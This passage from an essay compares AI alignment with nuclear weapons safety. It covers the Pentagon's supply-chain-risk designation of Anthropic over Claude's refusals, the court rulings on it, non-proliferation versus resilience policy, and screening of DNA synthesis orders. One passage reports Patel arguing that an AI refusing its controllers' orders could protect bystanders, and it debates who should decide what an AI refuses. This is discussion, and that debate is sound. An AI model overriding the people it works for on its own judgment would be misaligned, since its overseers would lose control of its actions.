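The dispute also complicates the claim that better control makes a weapon more usable (B3). Whoever commands a warhead controls it, and no safety switch has ever blocked a president's order. But Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some of the things government users asked for.

The Pentagon regarded the safety limits built into Anthropic's Claude as a defect and designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had relied on two different laws, so two courts reviewed the designation. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the company's technology was no riskier to national security than any other similarly opaque AI model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court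 in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

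A model that refuses some orders on ethical grounds threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when their use is ordered and never go off otherwise. The Army made much the same complaint about an extra safety switch in the 1950s.

Patel thinks an AI's capacity to refuse could be valuable, because soldiers and officials have sometimes prevented disasters by disobeying. He mentions the East German border guards who did not fire on the crowds in 1989. An AI that declined to help with an atrocity would protect bystanders from whoever controls it, which no improvement to a warhead has ever done. This is the most hopeful difference between alignment and nuclear safety engineering, and Argument B leaves it out.

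Refusing a customer works only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Patel expects that by 2028 a government refused by every leading company could run an open-weight model instead. He also asks who should decide what an AI refuses, since people disagree about whether a given refusal is virtuous or misaligned. Ben Thompson thinks an elected Congress and president should decide. Patel would rather have companies offer AI with different values and let customers choose, an idea he credits to Amodei. But a customer who wanted a weapon would choose an AI willing to help make one, so letting customers choose protects ordinary users from an overbearing government but does little to protect them from one another.

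### Limiting access or limiting damage

Governments kept the number of nuclear powers low by restricting access to materials and watching the few countries that could make them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "non-proliferation" for the equivalent AI policies, which include export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on releasing model weights. They think these policies will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. The policies would also take extraordinary powers to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw or one stolen model could cause trouble everywhere.

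Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage an attack can do, whichever model the attacker used. They give the example of fraudulent email. A marketing department and a thief may send the same persuasive message, so the model that writes it often can't distinguish between them. Email filters, web browsers and operating systems can still stop the fraud, even when a person wrote the message. They add that tools for automatically finding software flaws have helped defenders more than attackers, because developers can run them before releasing a program.

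Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos Preview. It held back general release and first gave the model to companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before others had a similar tool. Ben Thompson goes further, arguing that AI will be the best defence against AI and that open models therefore make the world safer. That might hold for software, where one fix can protect millions of machines. It's less convincing where an attacker can quickly destroy something that takes defenders years to build.

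Fire shows both how well resilience can work and what it costs. Anyone can start a fire without spending anything. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on preventing and fighting fires and lost $55 billion to them. That is about five dollars of protection for every dollar of damage. The money pays for building codes, alarms, sprinklers and fire brigades, and hardly any of it goes to making matches safe. Societies took centuries to develop these protections, and their cities sometimes burned down in the meantime. Nielsen wants the same approach to AI but worries there won't be time for it. If defence proved too difficult in just one field, success in the others might not help.

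Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no treaty will keep AI as scarce as plutonium, but they are less convincing when they treat non-proliferation and resilience as rivals. Even an eight-month delay gives software companies time to fix many flaws, which an open release on the first day would not have done. Restrictions also carry risks. Ben Thompson warns that cutting China off from advanced chips gives it less reason not to attack the Taiwanese factories that make them. If AI were as decisive as nuclear weapons, a China without access to it might prefer that nobody had it.

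The two approaches overlap most in biology. Nobody can count the copies of a model, but anyone who uses one to make a biological weapon still has to obtain equipment and genetic material, and relatively few companies supply them. Those that sell synthetic DNA can check an order for dangerous sequences without knowing which model, if any, the customer consulted.
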